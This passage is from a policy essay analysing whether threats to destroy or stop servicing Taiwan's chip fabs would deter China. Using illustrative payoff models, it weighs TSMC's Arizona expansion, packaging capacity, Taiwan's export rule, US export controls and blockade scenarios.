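In other games, China blockaded Taiwan or disrupted its chip exports, which slowed the American teams without giving China any fabs. Teams losing the race near the end also quite often attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. Both moves resemble the reverse danger, because the attacker gains from the other side's loss.

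But losing Taiwan rarely decided the outcome of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that supply disruptions tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and made the game world less stable. This agrees with the arithmetic on installed chips, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the facilitators wrote many of the game's assumptions.

The games are much weaker evidence of what Beijing would do. Most of the players were Americans or Europeans, and they were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The game was about winning an AI race, which made them more likely to see Taiwan as a source of compute than as a dispute left over from the Chinese civil war. Three of the four authors facilitated the games and helped design them, and written reports covered only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits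 and say that the game's main purpose is teaching.

The facilitators also worried that they had made the loss of Taiwan too easy on the American teams. They had assumed that TSMC's Arizona plants would be producing by 2026 or 2027, but by 2024 they expected a delay until 2028. The first plant reached volume production in late 2024. They had better reason to worry about Arizona's capacity, which they expected to be far smaller than Taiwan's.

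## Does building fabs in Arizona strengthen the threat or weaken it?

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on plants in Phoenix, Arizona. As their output grows, W, the value to the United States of keeping Taiwan's fabs working, falls. This makes it more plausible that an American president would destroy Taiwan's fabs, but it also gives the president less reason to fight for Taiwan. Both effects are still small in late 2026, because Arizona makes only about a twentieth of TSMC's leading-edge chips and TSMC cannot yet package AI accelerators there.

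### What TSMC has built

Only the first of the planned fabs is running. It makes 4-nanometre chips, and Construction Owners' *TSMC expands Arizona footprint with new land purchase* estimates that it produces 24,000 wafers a month, at or near full capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the fab now contributes to TSMC's profits. Apple, its largest customer, expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

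| Fab | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Built; machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16, a refinement of it | Under construction; first machines due in September 2027 | By 2030 |
| Fourth | 2 nm or newer | Early site work | No date |
| Fifth | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December | No date |

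The first fab's 288,000 wafers a year are about 2% of the 15 million that TSMC shipped in 2025. TSMC doesn't publish Arizona's share of leading-edge production, but if each wafer sells for $20,000, the fab brings in about $1.4 billion a quarter. TSMC reported third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion on its October earnings call, and said that 5-nanometre and newer processes, which include 4-nanometre, made up 69% of wafer revenue. Arizona's share of the leading-edge total is therefore roughly 5%.

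Arizona's share will rise slowly, because TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. The company told analysts in October that it would build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. Its 2-nanometre capacity, now growing in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, should more than double in 2027. Arizona is also years behind Taiwan on each new process. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before Arizona is due to start.

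In April 2025, when TSMC planned to invest $165 billion in Arizona, its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the state would eventually have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips. The extra $100 billion he announced in July 2026 could raise that share. But on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told an analyst that he had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customers' demand.

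At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, Donald Trump put the investment at $365 billion, and the White House repeated the figure the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC told Reuters that the total was still $265 billion. Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) says the money will pay for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. That may slightly overcount the fabs, because it treats all four of the latest additions as fabs, while Wei said that his "four or more" included packaging plants.

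### Packaging

TSMC still sends AI wafers made in Arizona to Taiwan for advanced packaging, but it broke ground on a packaging plant in Phoenix in April 2026. *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026) quotes TSMC executive Kevin Zhang as saying that the plant should offer two kinds of packaging before 2029. One is chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which most AI accelerators use and which places processors and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. The other stacks chips on top of each other.

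American companies might fill the gap sooner. Amkor, a packaging company that has an agreement with TSMC, is building a plant near Phoenix and said in 2025 that it would start production in early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico and offers a rival to CoWoS called EMIB-T. Wei told analysts in July that a shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth and that he welcomed the alternative. Meanwhile, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

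Packaging has a bigger effect on W than the wafer figures suggest. In the earlier example, a captured line making 5,000 wafers a month could supply about 2 million H100-equivalents of AI compute a year. On the same assumptions, Arizona's 24,000 wafers a month could supply about 9.5 million, more than half of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. This is an upper limit, because Apple and AMD would have to give up their wafers and South Korean companies would have to supply an enormous amount of memory. The accelerators would also be a generation old, because Nvidia's Rubin processors need a 3-nanometre process. Still, the estimate suggests that the United States could make a useful number of AI accelerators without Taiwan if it could package them. A large packaging plant could therefore reduce American dependence more than another fab would.

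### Engineers and research

In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that about half of the 2,200 employees at TSMC's first Arizona fab were from Taiwan. That share should fall as Americans gain experience, but each new process needs people who have already run it, and at first nearly all of them will be in Taiwan.

TSMC also develops its processes in Hsinchu. Wei said in July that developing a new technology, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. If a war cut Arizona off from Hsinchu, the Arizona fabs could keep making chips with their existing processes. They would have ASML's servicing and Japanese photoresist, which an occupier of Taiwan might not. But they would probably struggle to introduce the next process, even with the planned research centre, unless many Hsinchu engineers had escaped.

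Wei wants to make Arizona more self-sufficient, and in October 2025 he described the goal as an "independent" cluster of fabs, according to AZ Big Media's *TSMC revenue jumps 40.8%, looks to secure more land in Arizona*. David Feith, the former White House official, warned in Taipei in June 2026 that Americans were sometimes too optimistic about the pace. Fan reports that Feith dismissed rumours that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months and said that permits and labour restrictions could slow Taiwanese companies down. Feith also wanted those companies to move production of circuit boards and older kinds of chips to the United States, since servers need those too.

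### Taiwan's rule on its newest processes

Taiwan's government tries to keep TSMC's best technology at home. Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (May 2025) reported that the government planned tighter controls on exports of advanced processes and on chip investment abroad. Until then, fabs abroad were usually supposed to be at least one generation behind Taiwan's, a principle called "N-1". Late in 2025, officials described a stricter "N-2" rule, which would require a gap of two generations.

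The strictness of N-2 depends on which process counts as N. If N is the newest process in production, which was 2-nanometre in 2026, Arizona could make only 5-nanometre-generation chips and would have to wait for 3-nanometre until TSMC's next full generation, A14, entered production in Taiwan in 2028. If N is the newest process under development, A14 counts as N and Arizona can make 3-nanometre chips now. TSMC's plan to start making them there in 2027 fits only the second reading.

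Under either reading, Arizona could not catch up completely. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that TSMC intends to make A14 chips in Phoenix, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, hopes to be among the first customers. But TSMC has given no date, and under N-2 it would first have to be working on two newer generations in Taiwan. The rule therefore slows the fall in W and gives Taipei something to bargain with when Washington asks for more.

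### Subsidies and tariffs

Washington has used money and tariffs to bring the fabs to America. Under the CHIPS Act, it awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for the first three, according to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme. TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) says a fab costs four to five times as much to build in the United States, so this aid covers only part of the extra cost.

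In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed on a trade deal. *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (US Department of Commerce, 2026) says the deal provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring over the rest of the chip supply chain. The deal also limits what those companies would pay under American national security tariffs on chips. While a company is building a fab in the United States, it can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of those tariffs. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

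A company that used all of the smaller allowance would make 40% of those chips in the United States and import 60%. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has set a target of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. She is probably right about this decade, since 13 plants are planned for Taiwan.

### How Arizona changes an American threat

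Under the previous section's rule, destroying Taiwan's fabs early makes sense only if Taiwan's chance of holding out is below uH / (uH + W). With u at 0.2 and H equal to W, that threshold was 1 in 6. If the Arizona fabs halve W and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 2 in 7. A president might then destroy Taiwan's fabs when the island had a 25% chance of holding out, which would not have made sense before.

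W is unlikely to halve soon. If it fell in proportion to Arizona's share of leading-edge production, the threshold would be about 17% at today's 5% share and only 22% at the 30% share that Wei expected. W could fall faster than that, because in a shortage the government could send Arizona's chips to the armed forces and AI labs first, and the chips still missing would be the less valuable ones.

An early strike would still be unlikely, for two reasons. The first is the option of waiting. With a 50% chance of a later strike, halving W raises the threshold only from 1 in 11 to 1 in 6. The second is that the Arizona fabs might also reduce H, the harm of China running captured fabs. One small production line in Hsinchu would be less dangerous to American companies if they kept receiving millions of new accelerators a year. If H halved along with W, the threshold would not change.

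Fabs in Arizona probably strengthen the threat to withdraw servicing more than the threat to destroy the plants. An occupier's best hope of getting ASML's engineers back would be to offer chips to American companies that had no other source. The more those companies could buy from Phoenix, the longer Washington could refuse the offer and keep pressing the Dutch to refuse too. Withdrawing servicing also wouldn't require anyone to bomb a partner, so threatening it avoids much of the damage that talk of destroying TSMC has done in Taiwan.

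Fabs in Arizona also reduce G, the advantage China would gain in AI if American companies lost Taiwan's output. In the earlier example, G was 5, and Beijing held back only if it was certain that Taiwan's fabs would stop. If G fell to 2.5, a probability of about 0.92 would be enough to deter it.

### Would the United States still defend Taiwan?

The gain in deterrence could easily disappear if Beijing also concluded that the United States was less likely to fight. Suppose the Arizona fabs double Beijing's estimate of the chance that a president would order a strike, from 0.1 to 0.2, and the strike would work 80% of the time. If war alone would stop the fabs half the time, q, the overall chance that they stop, rises from 0.54 to 0.58. In the first section's example, that makes an attack less attractive by 0.04 × 30, or 1.2.

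Now suppose that a war with the United States would inflict losses of 40 on China and that Beijing puts the chance of one at 50%. This risk accounts for 20 of the 30 in C, the other losses from attacking. If the chance falls from 50% to 47%, C falls by 1.2, which eliminates the gain. The numbers are invented, but the risk of fighting the United States is probably one of the largest expected losses China faces, so a small change in that risk can outweigh a large change in the credibility of a strike.

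Whether fabs in Arizona would make the United States less likely to defend Taiwan depends on how much of its willingness to fight comes from chips. Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait in 1950, 37 years before TSMC existed, and Clinton sent carriers toward Taiwan when the company was still small. The United States also cares about its alliances with Japan and the Philippines and about keeping the Chinese navy from operating freely in the Pacific. A president who thought those reasons justified a war would still have them whatever Arizona produced. The fabs might change the decision of a president who doubted that and would have fought for the sake of the chips.

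Lutnick argued in September 2025 that making half of America's chips at home would help the United States defend Taiwan. He asked how America could get the chips it needed to protect the island if 95% of them came from there. He has a point, because a war would interrupt Taiwan's exports even if the United States won. Missiles, drones and military AI all need chips, so a country that can make its own can keep fighting for longer. Fabs in Arizona therefore make intervention easier to sustain, but they also weaken one motive for it. Lutnick was trying to persuade Taiwan to move half of its production, so he had reason to stress that the fabs would help America defend the island.

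### Shield, bribe or trap

Many people in Taiwan worry more that the Arizona fabs will weaken America's motive to defend them. When TSMC announced an extra $100 billion for Arizona in March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou, of the opposition Kuomintang, accused the government of selling the company to Trump as a protection fee. He objected that Taiwan was giving up what made it worth protecting without getting a promise of protection in return. The investment has since grown by another $100 billion. The January trade deal does not commit the United States to defend Taiwan.

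Lyle Goldstein, by contrast, fears that the investment could give the United States a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan and drag it into a war with a nuclear power (Goldstein 2026, *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*). He accepts that domestic fabs should in theory make the country safer by reducing its dependence on foreign suppliers, but he thinks the money may come to look like "a large bribe" to strengthen the silicon shield. He also argues that guarding TSMC's plants in Taiwan cannot justify American intervention.

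Goldstein's fear is plausible while the Arizona fabs depend on Taiwan, but it becomes less plausible as the project nears its goal of self-sufficiency. TSMC expects to employ more than 18,000 people at its Phoenix sites, and their jobs would be at risk if engineers, new processes and packaging stopped coming from the island. TSMC also hasn't spent most of the money it promised, so it could still slow its spending if relations soured. But a fab that could run without Taiwan would give its workers and customers much less reason to want American intervention, and they might even profit from the chip shortage.

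Officials in Taipei have been telling American foreign policy experts that Taiwan is "indispensable" to the American economy and national security, according to Goldstein. For now they have good evidence, since the island has all of TSMC's 2-nanometre production and will keep most of the company's newest capacity even if Arizona reaches the planned 30%. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said at the June forum that anyone who thought the United States was hollowing out Taiwan's chip industry had not been to Hsinchu or Tainan for a long time. The industry is still growing, but that doesn't settle Ma's worry, because the United States could become better able to live without Taiwan's fabs even as they expand.

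### Why TSMC went abroad

TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, doubts that the silicon shield protects Taiwan. He told the *Harvard Business Review*'s podcast that TSMC built fabs abroad because Taiwan is short of electricity, the Taiwanese site NOWnews reported in December 2026. The island shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025.

Electricity can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC is building more than twice as many plants in Taiwan as abroad. In 2022 Chang said the company had gone to Arizona at the urging of the American government, and complained that making chips in the United States cost 50% more. He had retired in 2018, two years before TSMC chose Phoenix. Wei credits demand from American customers, and the company also has tariffs to consider. But if Chang is right that power will limit growth at home, some of the expansion would have to happen abroad even if Washington stopped asking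 for it, and Taipei's export rule could only influence which processes moved.

Arizona's fabs will depend most on Taiwan in the second half of this decade. TSMC's American packaging plant is not due until shortly before 2029, and 2-nanometre production in Arizona may not start until 2030. If Beijing believes that chips are an important reason for the United States to defend Taiwan, it can expect that reason to weaken in the 2030s, which gives it some incentive to wait. By then American companies would also lose less if Washington destroyed the Taiwanese fabs or stopped ASML from servicing them.

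## Would Beijing be deterred by the loss of the fabs?

China's leaders could fully believe the threat and still attack if losing the fabs mattered too little to change their decision. How they weigh the fabs in private is unknown, so the available evidence is what Chinese officials and commentators say publicly, how Beijing has treated Taiwan's chip industry during past disputes, and how other countries behaved in crises that put their trade at risk.

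### A claim older than the chips

David Sacks thinks the fabs hardly matter to Beijing. He wrote in a Council on Foreign Relations article that China's determination "would be just as strong if Taiwan were a poor, agrarian society". History supports his view of Beijing's motive. Communist troops tried to capture Kinmen, an island held by Taiwan's government, in October 1949, and Chinese artillery shelled it heavily in 1954 and 1958. Taiwan's main exports then were sugar and rice, and Morris Chang did not found TSMC until 1987.

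The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 doesn't mention chips either. It names three situations in which the state would use force: Taiwan secedes, something happens that would lead to secession, or peaceful unification becomes impossible. The Taiwan Affairs Office's full-page rebuttal of the broken nest article in 2021 might mean that the proposal worried someone in Beijing. But the article was also useful for propaganda, so the rebuttal is weak evidence of how much the fabs matter to Beijing.

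Sacks concludes that China would not attack Taiwan in order to gain TSMC, and that the prospect of capturing only destroyed fabs would not deter it. He says that if China's leaders use force, they will already have accepted the economic costs.

Chang also doesn't believe that TSMC can stop China from using force, according to SETN's *張忠謀罕見吐真言* (2026), a Taiwanese report on his December 2026 interview. He had earlier told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the chip industry was Taiwan's silicon shield, though he added that a war would destroy TSMC along with everything else, yam News reports. Chang has met Xi Jinping at Asia-Pacific summits as Taiwan's envoy, but that doesn't give him inside knowledge of how Xi would decide on a war.

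Sacks's point about accepted losses doesn't rebut McKinney's reply that China has held back for 75 years because the losses would have been too great. Any government that knowingly starts a war has accepted the losses it expects, but it might not have started the war if it had expected greater ones.

Xi's record suggests that he will accept large economic losses for political aims, but not unlimited ones. His government began a campaign against China's technology companies in late 2020 and continued it even as it wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value. But the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy within weeks in late 2022, after protests and a sharp economic slowdown. Neither policy cost nearly as much as the 11% of GDP that Bloomberg Economics estimates China would lose in a war over Taiwan.

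Michael DeSombre, the senior American diplomat who thinks that deterrence will hold, calls Xi a "rational actor" who calculates strategic risks. The Taipei Times quotes him as saying that war won't happen if Xi realises that it can't succeed "without substantial consequences". Anyone who threatens the fabs makes the same assumption about Xi. It can be true even if chips are a minor consideration for him, because a small loss can decide a close choice.

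### Chinese writers who describe the fabs as a prize

Some Chinese commentators do describe the fabs as worth having. McKinney's best example is Chen Wenling, an economist who had worked in the research office of the State Council, China's cabinet. In a speech that became public in June 2022, she said China must seize TSMC to secure its industrial supply chains.

McKinney leaves out the condition Chen attached to her remark. Bloomberg reported at the time that she was discussing what China should do if the West imposed sanctions as destructive as those on Russia. She also complained that TSMC was moving production to the United States. In her view, China should seize TSMC once it could no longer count on buying the company's chips.

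McKinney also quotes Chen Feng, a popular columnist, who called Taiwan's chip industry a potential "springboard" for transforming China's economy and escaping the middle-income trap, in which growth stalls before a country becomes rich. But the column was published in December 2022 with a title about the dawn of *peaceful* unification quietly breaking. It is evidence that Chen values the industry, but not that he would support a war to gain it.

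Hupan Kanju, the social media account that promised in August 2026 to protect TSMC after unification, also assumed an orderly handover. According to yam News, it addresses companies worried about their property, professionals worried about their careers and families worried about stability. It proposes to combine Taiwan's precision manufacturing and service to customers around the world with the mainland's huge market. A captured TSMC would have few of those customers left, so China could probably get what the account describes only without a war.

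Donald Trump went further than any of these writers when he told Bloomberg in 2024 that the chip plants were the "apple of President Xi's eye" and that China would hesitate to bombard Taiwan for fear of losing them. McKinney thinks this may be an overstatement, and he concedes that his own Chinese examples are not conclusive. He says only that influential people in China think in such terms.

Chinese commentators' calls to seize TSMC are weak evidence that China's leaders want the fabs. China has thousands of commentators on Taiwan, and a few would probably make such calls whatever the leadership thought. Suppose there is a 90% chance of seeing these statements if the leaders badly want the fabs and a 70% chance if they don't. Someone who began by thinking it 30% likely that the leaders want them should then raise that estimate only to about 36%. Official silence is equally weak evidence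 that they don't want the fabs, because a government that did would have good reason not to admit it.

Beijing's behaviour is better evidence than what its commentators say. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in August 2022, China imposed several trade sanctions on Taiwan but spared its chip industry real harm. It banned exports of natural sand, supposedly a blow to chipmakers, but GZERO Media's *Will a silicon shield help protect Taiwan* points out that chipmakers use high-purity quartz, mostly from the United States. Beijing evidently valued its supply of Taiwanese chips more than a stronger show of anger, but that doesn't mean it values the chips more than gaining Taiwan.

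### What an extra 15 percentage points is worth

In the first section's model, Beijing weighs the value of taking Taiwan (V) and of capturing working fabs (F) against the harm to China if the fabs stop (K), its other losses from war (C) and the value of leaving things as they are (S). Beijing's estimate of the chance that the fabs stop is q.

Beijing may already expect war alone to stop the fabs. Chang thinks it would, and yam News reports that Taiwan's economy ministry and outside experts expect shortages of foreign materials and unstable power to paralyse the plants quickly even if nobody damages them. Suppose Beijing puts q at 0.8 without a threat and 0.95 with one. The threat then makes an attack less attractive by 0.15(F + K), which is 4.5 if F is 10 and K is 20, as before.

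With V at 50, C at 30 and S at 5, that is enough to deter an attack. Attacking beats waiting by 1 without the threat (50 + 2 − 16 − 30 − 5) and falls short by 3.5 with it. But the threat prevents a war only if V is between 49 and 53.5. If V is lower, China would not attack anyway, and if it is higher, China attacks despite the threat.

Nobody outside Beijing can know V that precisely. If every value from 30 to 80 is equally likely, there is a 9% chance (4.5/50) that V falls in the range where the threat matters. If Beijing saw only a 50% chance that war alone would stop the fabs, and the threat raised that to 90%, the chance would be 24%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what it means for a threat to work at the margin. A 9% chance of preventing a great-power war would be very valuable if the threat had no downside.

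If China would lose 40 from a war with the United States, as in the previous section's example, raising Beijing's estimate of the chance of American intervention from 50% to about 61% would deter it as much as the threat to the fabs. If the status quo became more tolerable to China, with S rising from 5 to 7, it would hold back without any threat to the fabs, which supports McKinney and Harris's argument for pairing their threat with reassurance.

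A political crisis could also stop the threat from deterring Beijing. If Taiwan moved towards formal independence and S fell from 5 to 0, attacking would beat waiting by 1.5 even with the threat in place. Chinese leaders would then be choosing between a war and a loss that they might not survive politically. The threat is therefore more likely to prevent a war that Beijing would start because the moment looked favourable than one it felt forced to fight.

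The range would also move if Beijing saw a gain in cutting off chips to American AI companies. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) warns that taking Taiwan could erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. If Beijing counted this as a gain of 5, it would attack despite the threat at any V above 48.5, instead of 53.5.

### Do trade chokepoints prevent wars?

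Pham and Scholten call the supply chain behind TSMC the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. Their theory starts from a weakness in the older idea that trade prevents war. A country that depends on another's oil or farmland might take them by force, as Japan did with the oilfields of the East Indies. It cannot seize a chip industry this way if the industry's suppliers are abroad.

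*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), a study in the *Review of International Political Economy*, concludes that complex supply chains on the whole reduce conflict and that bringing production home can make it more likely. It compares all international crises to see which ones escalated, and adds a case study of chips in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. Its central variable, introduced in a 2023 conference paper with the same title, is how far the goods that two countries trade depend on inputs from abroad.

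The study uses qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method for finding which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. Researchers code each crisis for conditions such as heavy trade or foreign inputs, and for whether it escalated. They then group the crises that share a combination of conditions and use logic to remove conditions that make no difference. Ide and Mello's *QCA in International Relations* reviewed studies that used the method between 1987 and 2020 and found that peace and conflict was one of the most common subjects.

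QCA normally reports consistency and coverage instead of effect sizes. Suppose that 50 crises involved goods with many foreign inputs and that 40 of these did not escalate. The consistency is 40/50, or 0.8. If 200 crises in total did not escalate, the coverage, which is the share of those 200 that involved such goods, is 40/200, or 0.2. But if 80% of the crises without such goods also did not escalate, foreign inputs would have made no visible difference. A high consistency therefore has to be compared with how often crises without the condition do not escalate.

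This makes the study hard to apply to Taiwan. It finds a general pattern but gives no number we could use for q, F or K. Supply chains as complex as TSMC's have existed for only a few decades, and very few crises have been between nuclear powers. The study also examines only whether disputes get worse once a crisis has begun, but a Chinese government that had planned an invasion for years might create the crisis only as a pretext.

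The theory is also mostly about F. It explains why conquest would not deliver working fabs, but a government that wants the island for its own sake may not mind. Pham and Scholten note that Russia invaded Ukraine for old-fashioned, extractable resources and could redirect its energy exports afterwards. Yet Russia also relied on Western chips and aircraft parts that it could not make, and it invaded anyway.

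Trade may also survive a war. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, an article in *International Security*, argues that states often have good reasons to keep trading with an enemy, and that these reasons grow stronger the more their economies depend on each other. Ukraine, for example, carried Russian gas to Europe through its pipelines for almost three years after the full-scale invasion, until the end of 2024. If leaders expect trade to continue, the fear of losing it deters them less.

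This is an argument for destroying Taiwan's fabs rather than cutting off their supplies, because an occupier without working machines would have no chips to trade for supplies.

### The export-control paradox

McKinney's point implies that American export controls, though meant to weaken China, can make an attack on Taiwan more attractive. The controls lower K, and they also raise F if China's search for substitutes fails.

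Something similar happened in 1941. The United States cut off Japan's oil in August, and four months later Japan went to war to capture another supply.

The table shows how much China would gain by attacking rather than waiting, depending on how the controls turn out. V, C and S are the same as before, and a negative number means China holds back.

| China's position | F | K | Gain if q is 0.5 | Gain if q is 0.95 |
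|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can buy Taiwan's chips | 10 | 20 | 10 | −3.5 |
| Controls bite and substitutes fail | 16 | 12 | 17 | 4.4 |
| Controls bite and substitutes succeed | 3 | 5 | 14 | 10.4 |

If China thinks it has an even chance of capturing working fabs, failure is the more dangerous outcome. If China is almost sure the fabs will stop, F barely matters, and success is more dangerous because China has so little left to lose. When the fabs are certain to stop, China attacks whenever V − C − S exceeds K. Here V − C − S is 15, so once controls push K below 15, even a fully believable threat to the fabs cannot deter an attack.

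McKinney leaves out the purpose of the controls, which is to slow China's military and AI development. That could increase Beijing's losses or risks in a war and so raise C. In the middle row, C would have to rise by more than 4.4 for the threat to deter China again. The controls should be judged by whether they raise C by that much, which is uncertain.

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (2025), a working paper from the French research centre CEPII, reaches a similar conclusion using a quantitative model of trade and conflict between the United States and China. In the model, decoupling can raise the risk of escalation by weakening each side's reasons for restraint. The paper also estimates that America's growing dependence on Chinese products has made disputes with China more expensive for the United States. Reducing that dependence could make American intervention more believable, which would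 again raise C. The paper assumes that the economic cost of war affects the probability of escalation, so it can't settle the argument with Sacks about whether that cost matters.

### How self-sufficient is China?

China is still far from self-sufficient in chips. Its Made in China 2025 plan aimed for the country to produce 70% of the chips it used by 2025. The research firm TechInsights estimated that plants in China, including foreign-owned ones, met about 23% of the country's demand in 2023. These percentages measure value and include simple chips, which China makes in large numbers, so they are a poor guide to its self-sufficiency in AI chips.

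Pham and Scholten put China's share of high-end AI computing power at about 15% and the United States' share at 74%, though they note that the Federal Reserve considers such data uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates are similar. Both sets of figures show where the chips are, not who made them, and TSMC made many of the chips in China.

Epoch AI's other figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its new AI compute China makes. In the earlier example, the world added 60 units of compute in a year and Huawei made at most 1.4 of them. If China received 10% of the new compute, or 6 units, Huawei supplied less than a quarter of it. Including other Chinese designers would raise the domestic share. But Huawei also needs foreign memory chips, so China is less self-sufficient than its share of finished accelerators suggests.

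K is therefore probably still substantial, especially since China's phone and electronics factories also need Taiwan's chips. F is substantial too, because SMIC's processes remain years behind TSMC's and China has no working EUV machine for production. For now, China looks closest to the table's middle row for AI chips and to its top row for most other advanced chips.

American policy has also become less consistent. Pham and Scholten point out that the Trump administration lifted controls on chip design software in July 2025 and began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerators case by case in January 2026. It has since cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies. TSMC makes the H200, so these sales give China more to lose if the fabs are destroyed. But accelerators already delivered would keep working during a war, so losing later shipments would hurt less for several years. China is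 therefore easier to deter when it depends on continuing sales than when it has a large stockpile.

Pham and Scholten recommend narrow controls that cover only technology with direct military uses and have expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They would accept a TSMC fab in Arizona but not an attempt to rebuild the whole supply chain in the United States. They admit that their advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected an invasion soon might prefer tight controls now and worry less about Chinese substitutes in the 2030s. DeSombre said in October that investors were overestimating the risk of a conflict by 2027, and if he is right, the longer view deserves more weight.

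Expiry dates would help only if Beijing believed them. After seven years of tightening and loosening, Chinese leaders could reasonably expect any relaxation to be temporary and keep replacing foreign suppliers. McKinney's paradox would then persist even under a more generous policy.

### Blockade and political pressure

China could also try to gain control of Taiwan without landing troops. *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, an interview published in May 2026, warns that the path to a crisis "doesn't require anyone to fire a shot". Beijing has options short of invasion that could devastate Taiwan's economy or push Washington into steps that would devastate the world economy.

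China is already putting pressure on Taiwan with patrols that nobody would answer by wrecking a fab or ending service to TSMC. In mid-August 2026, the aviation company Apex spotted a Chinese maritime militia boat, a coast guard cutter and a research vessel more than 30 nautical miles off Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast. The Taipei Times reports that Taiwan's defence ministry accused China of using law enforcement and research as pretexts to expand its activities without triggering a conflict. All the Chinese ships stayed outside Taiwan's restricted waters.

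A full blockade would be far more serious. Taiwan keeps only about 11 days' supply of liquefied natural gas, which generates nearly half of its electricity, so rationing would soon reach the fabs. But both threats are designed to deny working fabs to an occupier, and since a blockade involves no occupation, it would not call for either.

If Taiwan eventually gave in, China might get the fabs in much better condition than after an invasion. The staff would still be there, and foreign governments might find it harder to justify a permanent cut-off after an agreement signed in Taipei. Hupan Kanju's promises would be useful in this kind of takeover, since TSMC's managers and engineers would have to decide whether to stay.

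A threat that applied only to invasion could therefore lead Beijing to choose a blockade. Suppose a blockade would do China 13 units of harm, including the risk of American intervention, and had a 30% chance of forcing Taiwan to accept unification. If it succeeded, the fabs would have a 70% chance of continuing to run. Success would be worth 51 to China (50 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20), and failure would leave it with the status quo, worth 5. The blockade would be worth 0.3 × 51 + 0.7 × 5 − 13, or 5.8, which is more than the status quo.

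In the earlier example, without a threat to the fabs, invading is worth 6 to China, a blockade is worth slightly less, and waiting is worth 5. The threat lowers the value of invading to 1.5, which deters an invasion but makes a blockade China's best choice. Replacing an invasion with a blockade might still save many lives, but a blockade could grow into a war, and it would stop Taiwan's chips from reaching anyone while it lasted.

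Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a blockade would cut Chinese GDP by 8.9% in the first year, a much larger fall than in the United States. But China could end a blockade at any time and might then recover most of its chip supply. Ending an invasion that had ruined the fabs would not restore that supply. Roger Chifeng Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) describes Taiwan's concentration of chipmaking as a source of both vulnerability and influence. A blockade would exploit the vulnerability while preserving the industry.

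Pham and Scholten believe that supply chains could also deter this kind of pressure, if governments made clear which Chinese actions would bring retaliation and which reversals they would reward. The obvious retaliation would be for suppliers to reduce servicing of fabs on the mainland in stages as a blockade tightened, and restore it when the ships withdrew. This would not damage anything in Taiwan. The threat would be broad because China has many DUV machines, although its chipmakers have coped with losing some suppliers before. But if the MATCH Act ends much of this servicing in peacetime, Washington will have less of it left to withdraw when a blockade begins.
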